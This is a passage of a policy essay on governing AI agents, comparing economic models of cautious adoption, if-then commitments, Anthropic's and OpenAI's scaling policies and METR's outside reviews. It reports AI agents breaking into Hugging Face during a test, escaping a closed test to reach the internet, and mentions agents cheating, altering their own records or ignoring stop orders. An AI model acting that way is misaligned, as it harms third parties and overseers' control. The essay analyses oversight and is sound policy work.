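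Rules also take time to write once the wait ends. In 2023 the FAA expected a final rule to take about five years, including 18 months for an advisory committee's recommendations. If the remaining steps still take three and a half years and begin when the ban ends in January 2028, passengers will get their first comprehensive safety rules in the middle of 2031. If AI keeps progressing at its recent pace, a rule that took as long would apply to agents very different from the ones that prompted it.

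Congress also postponed much less regulation than the phrase "learning period" suggests. The FAA has licensed launches throughout, set requirements for crew training and life support, and required companies to show that they can pay for damage. Federal accident investigators were already in place when SpaceShipTwo crashed. Most importantly, the ban never stopped the FAA from protecting people on the ground. Congress was willing to let passengers take the risk because they had read about the danger and signed away their right to sue the company. A shop owner who lets an agent work on the shop's own files is in much the same position as those passengers, but Hugging Face was in the position of the people on the ground, who had not agreed to take the risk.

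## Can obligations be set now and tightened as evidence arrives?

Congress set an end date for its ban on spaceflight safety rules, then repeatedly postponed it. A government or a company could instead put modest duties on AI agents now and state in advance what evidence would lead it to tighten or loosen those duties. Economists who have modelled this approach disagree about whether society should slow down while it learns, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is dangerous.

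### Learning by waiting or by using

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one might be dangerous. If it is, the danger appears at a random date, and some of the industries that have switched cannot switch back. The date doesn't depend on how many have switched, so each year in which no danger appears is evidence that the technology is safe, even if few industries use it.

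Under these assumptions, adoption should start slowly and speed up as a disaster looks less likely. In the paper's example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, a danger takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries using the technology when it appears can't switch back. The chance of danger falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one. If it grows at 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years, partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

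Acemoglu and Lensman say the true values are hugely uncertain and early use might help people learn, so these figures are not a timetable for AI. A more robust result is that companies adopt too fast when others bear part of the damage. A uniform tax may not fix this, because the companies keenest to adopt may be the ones that would harm others most. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the riskiest industries until it has a longer record.

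Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people learn about a technology's harms only by using it and are likelier to notice them when use is wider. Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does damage of 5 per period if it is dangerous. Without learning, using it would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger was below 20%. In Gans's model, a period of full use reveals whether the technology is dangerous, and people can then withdraw a dangerous one. Ignoring discounting, this makes full use worthwhile up to a one-in-three chance of danger. Delaying use would only postpone the benefits and the discovery of any danger.

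The advice changes if people can't undo their use of the technology. The table shows how the chance to learn affects the best amount of early use in Gans's model.

| How people discover harm | They can undo its use | They can't undo its use |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using the technology | Use more | Use less if it looks worthwhile, but perhaps more if it doesn't |
| By studying it in a laboratory | No change | Use less if it looks worthwhile, otherwise no change |

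Irreversibility makes an optimist more careful, because mistakes can't be undone. A pessimist who would otherwise reject the technology may still try a little of it, because a good result would allow full use. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, challenges supporters of a pause by stating that "the case for a pause is a case for learning about those harms".

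Agents fit neither model exactly. Developers can learn from tests how often an agent cheats, but they can learn only from real use whether a shop's customers notice a wrong charge. Testing can also do harm, contrary to what Gans's laboratory case assumes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology over time and can't scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society. The company knows at least as much about this as the regulator, and it is more willing to gamble because it gets more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company knows or how willing it is to gamble.

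Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology at each date. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, given what it has learned so far. They prove that no other tax or limit in their model guarantees society a better result in the worst case. Roughly, a company stays below the cap only when it sees a reason for caution, and a reason strong enough to slow a company that is keen to expand is strong enough for everyone else.

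They also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. This matters because companies have little reason to respect a limit they expect the regulator to drop.

Because the company can't scale down, the cap can stop rising after bad news, but lowering it would achieve nothing. The model therefore supports starting with a strict limit on uses of agents that nobody can undo, and loosening it as reassuring evidence arrives. Starting with light duties and tightening them makes more sense where people can reverse their decisions, as they can with most of an agent's permissions.

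Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it, and they aren't sure that AI needs one yet. Writing in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, they said a 2023 open letter demanding a pause was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

### What it is worth to see the harm

Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, full use yields 10 in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, full use yields nothing and causes a single loss of 200. Full use in both periods is worth

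**0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2**

so it is a bad bet. A trial at one-tenth scale in the first period, followed by full use only if nobody sees any harm, is worth

**0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 20 = 7.9**

The trial gives up most of the first period's benefits but cuts the possible loss from 200 to 20.

If nobody can see the harm, the trial is not worth running. Moving to full use after it would be worth −10.1, even if the trial's loss counts towards the 200, and staying at one-tenth scale in both periods would be worth −0.2. The best choice is not to use the technology, which is worth 0. Being able to see the harm is therefore worth 7.9.

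A trial that can miss the danger may not be worthwhile. If the trial detects a dangerous technology with probability q, the plan is worth 18q − 10.1, which is positive only when q is above about 56%. In Gans's model, a trial at one-tenth scale would have only a 10% chance of revealing the danger, so it wouldn't be worth running.

Now suppose people can stop the harm partway. A dangerous technology causes a loss of 50 in each period of full use and 5 in a trial.

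| Plan | Nobody can see the harm | People see the harm and stop |
|---|---|---|
| Full use from the start | 8 | 13 |
| Trial, then full use | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| No use | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down lowers the value by 3.6 whether or not we can see the harm, and being able to see the harm raises it by 5 whether or not we slow down. Slowing this technology down would therefore be a mistake, but it would be worth giving up as much as 5 to find out what it does. None of the three papers draws this conclusion about agents, but it is reasonable to infer from them that logs, incident reports and other means of observing harm can be worth building even when a slowdown is not worthwhile. They are worth building only if somebody can act on what they reveal, and OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in June but let the test continue.

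### If-then commitments

AI companies have mostly used if-then commitments, which are simpler than an adaptive speed limit. If a model is measured to have a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay deployment or even development until they are ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

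In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model that could coach a malicious non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could release it only in ways that reliably stopped determined users from getting such advice, and would have to make theft by terrorists highly unlikely. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't even store the model.

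Nobody can test for that trigger directly, because the ideal experiment would have volunteers build weapons. Testers instead give models easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails them is probably far from the trigger, but passing is much weaker evidence that a model is near it, since answering questions is easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests suggest the capability is near.

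If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about the future. Someone who expects a dangerous capability next year and someone who never expects it can sign the same commitment, because the sceptic expects to do little beyond running the tests. The online shop could make a small commitment to have a person approve every deletion if the coding agent ever gains access to the backups. Utah's pilots use a similar condition to loosen oversight, since a system that agrees with physicians often enough can move to lighter supervision.

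Karnofsky acknowledges that the method works better for a few large disasters than for harm that builds up through many small incidents. No capability test gives warning of small overcharges that add up, so people have to notice them and respond, which again requires logs and reports.

Karnofsky never thought voluntary commitments would be enough. He expected outside audits and industry standards to follow within a year or two, and thought policymakers might be ready to write regulations after about two years, which would have been September 2026. California's SB 53 still lets developers choose the thresholds.

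### What the companies promised

Three companies had published detailed frameworks by 2024. OpenAI graded its models from low to critical risk. It would not deploy a model that still rated above medium after safeguards, or continue developing one that still rated above high. Anthropic promised to pause deployment and development as needed to keep its safeguards ahead of its models. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" but decided case by case which safeguards each level required.

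OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios. Anthropic had already rewritten its own in February. In the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, two thresholds matter most for agents. For each, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

| | AI systems that could commit sabotage | AI that automates research |
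|---|---|---|
| Threshold | People rely heavily on the systems, which have wide access to sensitive assets and enough independence and guile to raise the odds of a later catastrophe | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI |
| Anthropic's plan | Publish the systems' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring, and the level of risk | Log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment, pursue ambitious security research and submit its findings to outside review |
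| Recommendation for the industry | Make a strong argument that the systems won't commit such sabotage | Make a strong argument that neither users, thieves, insiders nor the models will cause a catastrophe |

Doubled speed means two ordinary years' progress in one year. If the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" this pace.

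Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop Anthropic's work. Anthropic commits to delaying that work, if necessary, only when it clearly leads every competitor or when every competitor at the frontier has strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. The commitment doesn't cover a close race against a careless rival, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

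The earlier policy was stricter. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes it as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The company now argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument is serious, and Karnofsky anticipated it in 2024 by suggesting an "escape clause" that would release a developer from its promises if a less careful rival was close to overtaking it. The new policy makes that exception the default, since Anthropic now promises to delay only if rivals are far behind or careful themselves.

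*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical blog post, accuses the company of abandoning its commitments and notes that Karnofsky himself now thinks specific commitments were a mistake. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* responds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers didn't make similar commitments, but concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself more tightly. Both are right, because Anthropic kept to the letter of its policy, but anyone who relied on its promise to pause was relying on something the company could withdraw.

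### What happened when the evidence arrived

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the old policy, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force. But it added that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

The new policy requires a risk report every three to six months. METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on automated research and said in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and framing, and because people answer such questions unreliably. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also drew heavily on internal evidence that the public couldn't see.

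Anthropic's August report did better, but it did not settle the matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found that the report had understated how much AI was accelerating research, and thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

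METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic's threshold also refers to a doubling, but it concerns capabilities as a whole, and models are weaker on open-ended work.

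Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the statement. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published safety documentation saying its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

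The difference could affect when outside review becomes compulsory. The July policy requires it when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, it is unclear whether the requirement applies yet. Anthropic has been inviting METR to do reviews anyway, so the ambiguity may have had no effect so far.

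OpenAI paused some work twice. On 18 August, four weeks after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now has no live internet access and that OpenAI's strongest models continually test the company's containment.

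The September pause was a response to something a model had done, not to a score on a capability test. Such a trigger is much easier to recognise and leaves less room to dispute whether anyone has crossed a line. But it takes effect only after a safeguard has failed, so it suits failures small enough to learn from. The two pauses also show that a leading developer can stop some of its most valuable work for a week or two, but neither lasted long enough to test whether the developer would accept falling seriously behind its rivals.

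OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has introduced safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Thresholds let developers proceed until a test shows danger, whereas safety cases require them to show first that proceeding is safe.

A safety case such as "This agent can't delete the live database because it has no permission to" is short and easy to check, provided the permission settings are correct. "This agent won't delete the database because it is well trained" requires much more evidence, and people will disagree about how much is enough. Anthropic has also moved toward asking for strong arguments instead of fixed lists of safeguards, which it found too rigid. It acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

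### Who decides, who can change the rule, and how late

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, need to approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' AI already poses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is AI that improves AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, the people who decide whether AI is speeding up research dangerously are also trying to bring about that speedup.

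They may still admit to crossing a threshold. Anthropic said publicly that it had met one when it could have waited for more evidence. But investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, and that risk may have encouraged candour in a way that a voluntary policy doesn't.

Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes made the company more accountable, such as one in April 2026 that gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report. Others changed the thresholds. The first version required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and adapt on its own. In 2024 Anthropic decided that the abilities it first had in mind didn't justify those safeguards, so it made the threshold a checkpoint that leads to more testing instead.

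In its revision of 8 July 2026, Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress in AI research would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. This is reasonable if the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But Anthropic made the change a week before the date of the models that METR later thought might have crossed the early warning threshold. There is no evidence that the company was trying to avoid a finding. If a looser definition applied only to models whose training began after the change, outsiders would have less reason to wonder about the company's motives.

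*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* takes a harder line. It considers what triggers people might have written in 2020, such as deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and observes that AI models have since met or nearly met them, but no pause followed. The argument helps guard against getting used to warning signs, but it assumes that the people of 2020 would have chosen the right triggers. Karnofsky expected many early tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived within a year or two, and a company that could never revise them would have to keep using them anyway.

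Models may cross even a well-chosen threshold before anyone measures them against it. Risk reports can be six months apart. If the length of task that leading models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will more than triple in that time, so models could cross a threshold set at less than three times their current level between two reports. Anthropic also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the 30 days don't start until it makes that determination.

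The reviews also take time. METR published its doubts about the July models 113 days after the date the report covered, or about one doubling time. Anthropic can act before the measurements are complete because it counts what it expects as well as what it observes. But its decision then rests on a forecast, which outsiders find harder to check than a measurement.

### What outside verification would change

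METR's reviews show that an outside reviewer can correct a company's judgement of its own models. But METR could not publish most of its reasons, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that it had left things out. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic had seen the evidence and were still significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

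Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is better, because METR doesn't profit from Anthropic's models, but METR can't declare a threshold met or trigger any consequences when one is. A reviewer with those powers would largely solve the problem of companies judging themselves, though only a law or a binding contract would stop a company from rewriting the threshold afterwards. Reviewers could reduce delay by working inside the company all year, as OpenAI's embedded assessors are meant to do. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will also accept embedded evaluators, but will slow its progress only if the whole industry does.

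Verification also depends on choosing something an outsider can measure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares several proposed rules for slowing frontier AI. A pause on capability research requires a regulator to check that nobody is using computing power for that research. A minimum share of computing power for safety research requires the regulator to check how a company classifies its work. A cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe is closest to what people care about, but someone has to estimate that risk.

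A cap on risk may also be impossible to meet. In Gan's scenario, the regulator wants to limit the monthly risk without delaying development by more than a year, in case a rival catches up. Safety research would have to cut the danger from the final model about 57-fold. That would take at least 17 of the 30 months available, even if all computing power went to safety research. If the research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take about 34 months, and no rule could meet both limits. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the scenario's figures come from one group's judgements, so a regulator that announced both limits today wouldn't know whether they could be met.

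For agents, the easiest triggers to verify are probably events, such as an agent reaching a network that was off-limits, changing its own records or continuing to work after an order to stop. An inspector with good logs can check for these without estimating the odds of a catastrophe. Event triggers would miss a danger that gives no warning, so they can't replace capability tests. But OpenAI's agents did give warning when they reached the internet from a closed test in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If that had triggered a compulsory pause and a report to an outside inspector, OpenAI would have had to stop then.
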